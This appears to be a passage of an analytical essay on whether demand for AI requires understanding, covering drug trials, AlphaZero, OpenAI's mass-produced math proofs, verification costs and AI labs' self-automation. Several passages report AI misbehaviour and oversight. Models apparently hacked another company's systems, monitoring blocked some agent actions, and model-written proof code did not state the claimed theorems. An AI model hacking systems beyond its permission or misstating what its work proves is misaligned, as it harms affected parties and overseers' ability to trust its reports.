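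The patient does understand the operation in an important sense, since he knows that a diseased appendix can kill him and that the surgeon proposes to take it out. This supports only a weak version of the premise that people don't pay for what they don't understand. A buyer needs some idea of what the purchase is supposed to do for him, but he doesn't need to know how it works, or even be able to confirm afterwards that it worked.

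### Medicines without explanations

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. In between, people bought vast quantities of aspirin because it relieved their headaches. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how the drugs make people unconscious.

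A patient can notice that a headache has gone but not that a drug has prevented a stroke, so researchers use clinical trials to test drugs that prevent rare events. Suppose researchers give a new drug to a randomly chosen half of 10,000 people with high blood pressure. Over the next few years, 250 people in the untreated half and 200 in the treated half have strokes. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers can get this evidence by counting strokes, without knowing what the molecule does in the body or whether it came from a chemist, a lucky accident or a machine. American regulators ask for evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and they approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

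A check of this kind only finds what somebody looks for. From 1957 a West German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and the people who took it could tell that they slept. But it also caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it in pregnancy, and the company did not withdraw it until late 1961. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites thalidomide as a case of "shaky verification", in which the ability to make something outpaced the ability to check it. It is also evidence against the premise, because customers kept buying the drug for four years without understanding how it worked or what else it did.

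### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Anyone can see its moves and check that it wins, but the reasons for the moves are much harder to find because they are spread across a large neural network.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of those reasons. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and another network could learn it from examples. Then they picked chess positions in which the patterns they had kept mattered.

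Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied the lines AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions built on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions. So at least some of what had been beyond the best human players could be taught, as Hanson had argued about stronger minds in general. But four players are very few, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues had also set aside every pattern that another network could not learn, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never absorb.

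Chess players had been paying for engines for decades before this experiment. An engine's advice is useful even to a player who cannot explain why a move is good, because the player can test the move by playing against the engine.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. They make a good test because a mathematician can understand exactly what a theorem states, and may have wanted to know for thirty years whether it is true, without being able to follow the proof.

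OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The paper puts the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Some of the claims are easy to state. To multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each, the best known method needed a number of steps that grows roughly as n to the power 2.37. One manuscript lowers the exponent to 2.25, a jump that the mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes, compared to Bob Beamon's record long jump. For a table with a million rows, the lower exponent would mean about five times fewer steps if everything else were equal. (Everything else isn't equal,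 and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.)

The arguments can be hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who saw one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. His remark suggests that mathematicians read these papers because of the sender's reputation.

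OpenAI also supplied a way to check some of the main results without reading the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checking program is small and is not an AI model. It either accepts or rejects the proof, and someone who understands nothing of the argument can run it. About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof.

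But somebody still has to understand the statement at the top of the file, because Lean will happily accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Leech and colleagues noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported a count of mismatches, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network for mathematicians. Of 290 theorems that came with some Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one manuscript the model claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, while the headline theorem in the code is a corollary from the same paper. (OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result.)

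Something similar had happened with the company's most famous result. In September it had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, together with Lean code. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not match the written proof. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a correct solution. If so, the proof that a computer had verified differed from the argument in the paper.

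Within days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and fixed fourteen others. All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, as one would expect if the formal checks work, but three is a small number and many more errors may be undiscovered. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that validating the whole collection could take years. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

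Many mathematicians nevertheless accepted much of the collection provisionally. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some serious errors among those nobody had formalized. He wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. Publishing them would help with trust, because a record of successes alone doesn't show how often a method fails. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

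### When the buyer wants to understand

Others were angry, but not mainly about errors. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. Critics of the October release argued that mathematicians may be unable to build on a result if they do not know how it came about.

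The premise about understanding is true for these mathematicians because they want to understand, so a proof that nobody can follow is of little use to them. The premise does not extend to people who want the result for something else. An engineer who wants to multiply large tables faster needs a fast program that gives the right answers, and will not mind much if the proof of its speed is unreadable.

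People can also explain a result after it has been produced, as a separate piece of work. When an earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. For the October results, OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

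Nobody bought the 722 manuscripts, so they are not direct evidence of what customers will pay for. OpenAI paid for the computing and gave the results away. Journalists have described such releases as marketing for the companies' models, which seems right. If so, OpenAI's return did not depend on understanding the proofs. It may not even have depended on OpenAI choosing the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, and suspected the model had posed the problems as well as solved them. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's query about this.

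### What checking costs

If a buyer needs a check rather than an explanation, then demand for incomprehensible products depends heavily on what the check costs. Catalini and colleagues built an economic model around this cost. In their model, a firm can safely hand a task to a machine when two conditions hold:

cost of automating the task < the human wage for it,

cost of verifying the output < the amount the firm is willing to spend on verification.

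The paper says explicitly that neither condition mentions understanding, and that both can hold even when nobody could write a full specification of the task. Its examples of easy checking are protein structures and mathematical proofs. The October manuscripts suggest that this is a little too optimistic about proofs, since more than half of the results had no complete formal check and people still had to compare the statements.

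They expect the cost of automation to fall quickly as computing power grows, and the cost of verification to rise. The cost of verification depends on experienced people and on how long the consequences take to appear. Machines take over the routine work that used to give beginners experience, so expertise declines unless people deliberately replace the lost practice, for example with simulations. In the simplest version, the cost of verification is the expert's wage times the delay before results are known, divided by the expert's stock of experience. A bug in a short program may show up in seconds, but a bad corporate strategy may take five years to fail, and checking it early means paying somebody to take responsibility for a judgement. More experienced experts check better, but verification costs more if their wages rise faster than their skill.

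The objection from need would predict that firms stop buying where verification becomes too expensive. Catalini and colleagues predict that they will often carry on. Let L be the number of tasks that a firm gives to machines, τ the share that the machines perform as intended, and s the share that the firm can afford to check. The number of failures that slip through is then

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

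Suppose a firm gives machines 10,000 tasks, the machines do 98 percent of them as intended, and the firm catches every failure in the 40 percent it checks. It misses 0.02 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 120 failures. Checking 90 percent of the tasks would cost $300,000 more and reduce that number to 20. If each missed failure costs the firm $5,000, the extra checking saves $500,000 and is worth the money. But if customers and bystanders bear most of the damage and the firm loses only $500 per failure, the extra checking saves it only $50,000. The firm will then keep using the machines and checking only 40 percent of the tasks.

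So demand for a product doesn't disappear just because nobody can check it. It may just mean that the wrong people pay for the failures. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the main market failure of an economy that runs on AI agents, and recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance so that firms have a reason to pay for checks. They also expect a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones and won't pay extra for care, so the careless sellers undercut the careful ones. This lowers quality and may well reduce sales, but the cheap product remains on sale.

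Having one AI model check another is the obvious way to make checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2 percent of its answers. A checker with unrelated weaknesses that catches 95 percent of the mistakes would let through one bad answer in every thousand answers. If the checker misses half of the mistakes because it shares the model's training and blind spots, it would let through ten, and the user may feel just as safe.

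Lean avoids this problem for the steps of a proof, since the program that checks them doesn't share the model's weaknesses. But the problem remains if an AI model also translated the statement being proved into Lean. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said AI's ability to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones was changing mathematics. This should make checking much less work, but it also shifts the risk to the translation.

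The paper's argument is theoretical, and its assumption that verification will stay slow and depend on people may not hold. The example of mathematics suggests that verification can become much less work in fields where people can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer. This is much less likely in management or diplomacy, where they can't.

### Where the premise survives

Buyers have no practical way to check some results. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework at the base of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. At an hour a page, one person would need about seven months of full-time work to read it. Two mathematicians had meanwhile posted work towards a rival proof, and said they had a full version of tens of thousands of pages. At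 the same rate, 30,000 pages would take fifteen years. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called the rival proof "useless" in that form because nobody had checked it.

The physicists later released the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, and within hours outside groups had set AI agents to work on it and begun publishing their own explanations. Woit then argued, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the theorem was weaker than the company's announcement had implied, because the official description of the prize problem excludes that kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. Woit is a hostile critic, and Scientific American reported that the physicists had affirmed the result. But the code gave him a statement to compare with the problem, so he could object specifically to what the proof achieved without having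 read 1,147 pages.

When a buyer can't check a product, it may still rely on the seller's record or on a guarantee. Suppose a machine produces a design for a chemical plant. The design is worth $100,000 to the buyer if it works and will cause $2 million of damage if it doesn't. The buyer thinks it has a 90 percent chance of working, so it expects to lose $110,000 on average ($90,000 − $200,000) and should refuse the design even as a gift. The seller has seen many such designs in use and knows that 99 percent of them work. It offers to pay for any damage, which will cost it $20,000 on average, and asks $60,000 for the design. The buyer now expects to gain $30,000, and the seller expects to keep $40,000 before its other costs, although neither has to understand the design.

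The guarantee works because the seller knows more than the buyer about how often the designs fail. If the seller also had to guess, and guessed 90 percent, covering the damage would cost it $200,000 on average, and no price would be acceptable to both. A long record can supply the missing knowledge, but only if failures come to light. A surgeon who removes healthy appendixes may have an excellent reputation if the patients never learn that their operations were unnecessary.

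A guarantee is also worth no more than the seller can pay. A company with $10 billion cannot cover a loss of $10 trillion, and no insurer can compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the insurer too. If buyers thought a new machine carried a real risk of such a loss, and had no safe way to test it, they would have good reason to refuse it, whatever the seller promised.

The premise therefore holds for a buyer who cannot check the result, has no informative track record, cannot get a credible guarantee, and will personally suffer if things go wrong. It also holds for someone who wants the understanding itself. It fails for most other purchases. Buyers can also easily escape the condition about suffering the consequences, because a customer who buys an untested machine may benefit this year while the damage comes later or falls on somebody else.

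## Who pays for more capable AI, and for what

People buy particular things, such as an operation or a chess program, often without understanding them. Very few have ever wanted to buy an intelligence explosion. The objection from need rests on the assumption that an explosion can occur only if somebody demands the explosion itself. The stepwise reply is that customers can pay for each improvement separately, for ordinary reasons, and the improvements may add up to an explosion that none of them ordered.

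### One improvement at a time

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI model that gets 4 percent of invoices wrong. A new model gets only 2 percent wrong, which saves the firm more in corrections than the upgrade costs, so the firm buys it. The next model can also handle disputed invoices, and the firm buys that one too. If each model is 30 percent more capable than the last by some measure, then after twenty upgrades the firm's model is about 190 times as capable as its first.

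The firm will probably stop upgrading long before then, because its invoices will already be correct. The series of models will continue as long as some other buyer, perhaps a drug company, has a problem that current models can't solve and that is worth the price of a better one.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth thought that fiction leaves out these ordinary customers. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Knuth says novelists have written for decades about worlds with superintelligent machines. As far as he knew, none had realized that a world in which millions of people use barely intelligent machines, at essentially no cost, would almost surely come first.

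The stepwise reply works only if every step pays for itself or someone covers the loss. Suppose each new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $6 billion. Sales can then keep the series going. If one model in the middle would earn only $1 billion, its developer would lose $4 billion, and would accept that only if it expected later models to make up for it. Good's plan of 1962 had this kind of gap. It is hard to see who would buy the mechanical baby that comes just before the mechanical Newton, so someone would have to look ahead and pay for both. AI companies have mostly avoided this problem so far, because customers have paid for models well below the level of a human expert.

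The series also needs a supply of unsolved problems. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, Anders Sandberg described where they come from. People want solutions to old problems, companies develop products to meet that demand, and the products create new problems and possibilities as a side effect. Some people then earn a living by selling the products or by discovering new demands, so they have an interest in keeping the process going. Sandberg thought that something a few curious people had started could in this way become a self-supporting process of growth. (He added that some Luddites would earn a living by working against it.)

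He thought this growth could change direction. He imagined that the extremely small computer components expected around 2020 would arrive ten years late. In the meantime the industry might lower its expectations and write more efficient software, or switch to large numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030 it might have little use for the new components. So Sandberg's loop is a reason to expect continuing demand for new technology in general, but a weaker reason to expect it for more intelligent machines.

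### Laboratories as their own customers

Some of the most eager users of AI models are the companies that make them. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each. A model that makes them 10 percent more productive is worth up to about $100 million a year to the laboratory, before any outside sales. This is derived demand, because the laboratory wants more productive researchers to build and sell the next model.

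In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes where such demand might lead. He reasons that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, and that people are learning to automate tasks. Automating the tasks in AI research and development leads to recursive improvement of the technology. His longer report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), lists some of these tasks, including chip design, the development of training algorithms and the search for better network designs. None of them requires a machine that is good at everything. A laboratory can automate them one at a time, each to save money or time, without ever ordering a machine that redesigns itself.

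Chip makers have been doing something similar for decades. Naam points out in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. Derived demand kept this loop running, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Whether AI research will behave differently depends on the strength of its feedback loop, which is a separate matter from who pays.

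Sandberg's loop also operates within individual AI laboratories, where each round of automation makes the next one more valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude now generates so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Suppose that a change to a program takes six hours to write and four to review. Halving the review time would save two hours out of ten, or 20 percent. If a model then makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 4.6 hours, and halving the review time would save 43 percent. Automating the writing has therefore given the laboratory a much stronger reason to want a model that can review code.

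Anthropic has tried to measure how far the process has gone. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, rates AI research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

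An obvious weakness of the method is that Anthropic used Claude to judge how much Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. The two copies may well share blind spots. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access to its systems and data as its employees have. That access may let them check the figure.

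Even an accurate index would describe only who does the work, so it is better evidence about demand than about how fast the work goes. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Those agents used computing power that the company could otherwise have used to serve customers or train models. This figure also comes from Anthropic, but if it is roughly right, the company values the agents' work highly.

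### Buyers who want less than a superintelligence

The best argument that demand will stop short of a superintelligence is that buyers want help, and a machine with a mind of its own would be less helpful. The science fiction writer Charles Stross made this argument in a June 2011 essay, which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) introduced and CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces in full. Stross argues that human intelligence survived because it helped our ancestors survive, and that much of what comes with it is no use to someone who buys a machine to do work. He says we want machines that recognize our needs and take hints, but don't sleep for a third of the day or have motives of their own. He doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, or an abandoned software project that sues him for maintenance. He expects machines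 with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

Naam applies the same reasoning to companies and sees a "huge lack of incentive" to build machines with their own will. Google's search engine makes money without being sentient, and trying to make it sentient would take decades of open-ended spending for no obvious return. It would also raise awkward questions that few investors would want to deal with, such as whether switching the system off is murder.

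Both writers are probably right about cars and search engines, but a machine's motives are separate from its capability. Naam expects plenty of demand for an AI secretary that can follow complex instructions and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. A buyer who wants this has good reason to prefer a more capable secretary, as long as it remains a secretary. An intelligence explosion, by definition, only requires machines to be good at designing machines, and they could do this without being conscious or wilful.

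Some people also want a self-regarding AI, which Stross thinks nobody wants. One reader replied to his essay that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". A few enthusiasts are a small market, but they could matter if the cost fell far enough.

In a more careful version of the argument, Drexler thinks that the practical incentives to build a general, self-modifying agent are surprisingly weak, because buyers value an AI system for its services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. He also separates learning from competence. A human expert keeps learning while she works, but a company can sell a fixed version of an AI system that performs well and do the learning elsewhere. A hospital probably prefers a fixed diagnostic system, since it can test the version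 it has bought.

Drexler supports the claim that buyers do not want a superintelligence, but he rejects the conclusion that there will be no intelligence explosion. He thinks that AI services will eventually include developing new services, and that this is the most direct path to an explosion. In his account, customers never ask for a superintelligence, but they get superintelligent services because they keep asking for better translation and better medicine. He also expects somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to build one and the available services will make it easier.

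Buyers may also choose less capable AI because they don't notice the improvements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using scores from the Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. Anthropic's model led OpenAI's by 22 points, which under the usual chess-rating formula means voters would prefer it about 53 percent of the time. Stanford HAI concludes that companies must now compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

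But a buyer who asks for a more reliable model is often asking for a more capable one. Suppose a task has twenty steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task in about 36 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it in about 82 percent. A firm that wants to hand over the whole task would notice this difference at once, even though voters who compare single answers might barely notice it.

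### From tools to agents

An older dispute concerns whether firms want to hand over whole tasks. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that buyers would not be content with this, because people really want to reach their destination without driving rather than good advice about the route.

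His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law. If half the time a trading firm takes to act is spent waiting for a person to approve each trade, better software can at most double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the firm gives up more speed by keeping the person, who may eventually make its decisions worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves it suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

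Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, and it can do better whenever choosing its own data or experiments helps it learn. This proof holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act, which a buyer cannot take for granted. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

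The market has moved largely as he predicted. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic classed 57 percent of the use of Claude as collaboration with a person and 43 percent as tasks that the AI performed directly. By mid-2026, The Next Web reports, the coding agent Claude Code accounted for 4.5 percent of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book against building superintelligence, says that laboratories are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and because "Their users want it".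 These figures measure different things and do not form a trend line, but they all suggest that buyers are willing to delegate work to AI.

Anthropic's own agents increasingly act without human review, much as Gwern described. Mint reports that the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked roughly 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to a human. If a person had to approve every action at that volume, the agents would be useless.

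Failures on long tasks still hold buyers back, and the fear of disasters has also had some effect. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks become longer, measured by the time a person would need for them, which gives buyers a reason to want more capable models. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The fear of disasters therefore gives laboratories a reason to stop, at least for a while, that is unrelated to any shortage of customers.

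None of this refutes Stross, since a firm that buys an agent wants it to pursue the firm's goals, not its own. But his objection holds only if buyers are satisfied with something much more limited, and they do not seem to be. They also may not have a choice. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that engineers cannot simply choose to build docile tools, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. If so, customers who ask only for effectiveness may also get some of the motives that Stross wanted to leave out.

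### What the sales figures and surveys measure

The simplest evidence of demand is what customers pay. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In late September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put the figure at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Seven weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion, so either sales had jumped or the reports measured different things. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters in August.

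Even if these figures are only roughly right, a very large number of people and firms are paying for AI. Revenue doesn't show whether they gained anything from it, or whether the companies selling it made a profit. Paying for today's model also doesn't show that a customer would pay for one a hundred times as capable. But sales have grown rapidly as models have improved, which suggests that many customers value the improvements so far.

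Surveys of firms show a less dramatic rise. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey measures how many firms use AI rather than how much they spend on it, so a bakery where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated a whole department. Adoption can rise slowly while AI companies' revenue rises fast if existing customers use far more than before.

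In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent, although more large companies were scaling up agents. These are managers' own estimates, and a firm may need years to see an effect on profits. But the other companies are paying for AI without yet seeing an effect on earnings, so their demand depends partly on what they expect to gain later.

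MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a finding by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads, a rough measure of whether anyone wants the software, did not rise to match. If the largest increase in coding applied to everyone, programmers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

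The gap may exist because reviewing and testing are holding up releases, as Amdahl's law would predict. Some of the extra work may have gone into improving existing programs, which a count of releases would miss. Or users may already have about as much software as they have time for. This last explanation would most support the objection from need, because it would mean that derived demand for coding had outpaced final demand for programs. Downloads can't settle this, since much software is free and people can use a program more without downloading anything new. But the study does show that employers and programmers can buy a great deal of AI for its local benefits before anyone knows whether the final customer wants more of the product.

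### Spending ahead of sales

Investors are even further from the final customer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is much more than the AI laboratories' reported revenues, but not all of it pays for more capable AI, because some of the equipment runs existing models and some has little to do with AI.

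Investors who buy shares in the laboratories are relying more heavily on the future, since they are paying mostly for sales that have not happened yet. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is twenty times the highest estimate of its annualized revenue.

They can do this rationally even if they think those sales are unlikely. Suppose that a new model costs $10 billion to develop, has a 5 percent chance of finding enough customers to earn $400 billion, and will otherwise earn nothing. It earns $20 billion on average, so an investor with many such projects should fund it. Investors would have reason to reject it only if they thought the chance of finding those customers was below 2.5 percent, so the objection that there will probably be none is not enough to stop the project.

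But a small drop in investors' confidence can end the funding. An investor who lowers the chance of success from 5 percent to 2 percent expects a $10 billion project to return only $8 billion and should refuse to fund it, even if every existing customer is happy.

### How slowly organizations change

The returns investors can expect depend heavily on how fast the rest of the economy can put AI to use. In the 1998 debate, Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would have to work with people, companies and other machines that move at their own pace. It would need plenty of money and cooperation to change much. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades but had begun to see apparent productivity gains only in the few years before the debate, as they redesigned their procedures around the machines.

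Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by organizations, which is much slower. Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power. An accounting firm may likewise gain little from a more capable model until it has changed its procedures, its contracts and its staff's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, and the McKinsey and Demirer results are what one would expect early in such a process.

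This argument applies much less to the laboratories' own use of AI. Most of their staff know the technology well, work on computers and can change their procedures in a week. Claude's share of "led" work at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, while the share of American firms that use AI at all rose by 4 points in eight months. The measures are not directly comparable, but the difference in speed is large. More allowed for something like this when he wrote that advances in pure reasoning might be less constrained than physical and organizational ones.

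Slow adoption could still limit the laboratories through their budgets. Suppose investors put $100 billion into a new generation of models and want a return of 12 percent a year. If other firms can make full use of the models within three years, the investors need to get back about $140 billion. If those firms take ten years to reorganize, the investors need about $310 billion, and they have to stay confident throughout while the laboratory asks them to fund the next generation too.

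## Whether demand would run out before or during an explosion

Slow adoption delays sales, but demand could also fail permanently. People might lose the income they buy things with. The economy might run short of whatever machines cannot supply, so cheaper AI would add little. Or buyers might already have all the machine intelligence they can use. None of these depends on whether anyone understands the machines, so each could stop an explosion even if the premise about understanding is false.

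### Ford's paradox

Martin Ford, who runs a software company, argues in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that demand must fall if machines take most of the jobs. Nearly every consumer either has a job or depends on someone who does, so most would lose their income, and Ford sees no other buyers to replace them.

Ford applies this to the singularity. He writes that nothing is produced in a free market unless there is demand for it, which is almost exactly the first premise of the objection from need. But Ford's consumers understand the products and want them, and don't buy them only because they have no money.

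He expects machines that can do routine jobs to come before machines that match the best human minds, because they are much easier to build. The first kind put people out of work, and those who still have jobs become frightened and save more, as if they faced early, involuntary retirement, so sales fall. Truly intelligent machines would still need trillions of dollars of investment, which no investor would provide without expecting a healthy market for them. Technology "could essentially kill itself off" before the singularity.

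The idea resurfaced in 2026, when the investment-research firm Citrini Research told a similar story in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional look back from 2028 at an economy in which AI had replaced office workers and their spending had collapsed.

Automation is less certain to lower wages than Ford suggests. Jones (2026) contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can read scans, but radiologists also do other things, and they are now more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training them. Jones thinks that automating three-quarters of a job can raise its pay, because the remaining quarter becomes more valuable. Pay falls when machines can do the whole job, as may happen to Uber drivers with self-driving cars. Ford's paradox requires machines to do whole jobs across most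 of the economy.

### Who could buy instead of workers

Money that firms no longer paid in wages would still go to someone, because every sale is somebody's income. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considers an economy in which nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. He points out that the income still reaches human beings as long as people, or institutions that belong to people, own the companies. Average income would rise very fast, though he leaves open who would get it.

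Whether the owners would spend enough is a separate question. For example, an economy might produce 100 units of goods a year and pay 60 to workers and 40 to owners. If workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half, people consume 80 and the economy sells the other 20 as investment goods, such as new machines. If automation then raises output to 150, with 30 going to workers and 120 to owners, consumption rises to 90 (30 by workers and 60 by owners) even though wages have halved.

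Somebody must now buy the other 60 units as investment goods. If investors want only 40, firms will have unsold products and cut production, and Ford's downward spiral can begin. The danger he describes is therefore real, but it comes from a shortage of investment as much as from a shortage of consumers. An intelligence explosion would itself require heavy investment in chips, power stations and research. If investors expected good returns, they would be buying these when wage earners could not buy as much.

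Ford answers that businesses invest only because they expect consumers to spend later. That seems broadly right for private firms, but those consumers need not be wage earners. They could be shareholders, pensioners, or people who live on government payments. They could also be much richer people who want different things, which would shift sales from companies that make cheap phones to those that sell longer life.

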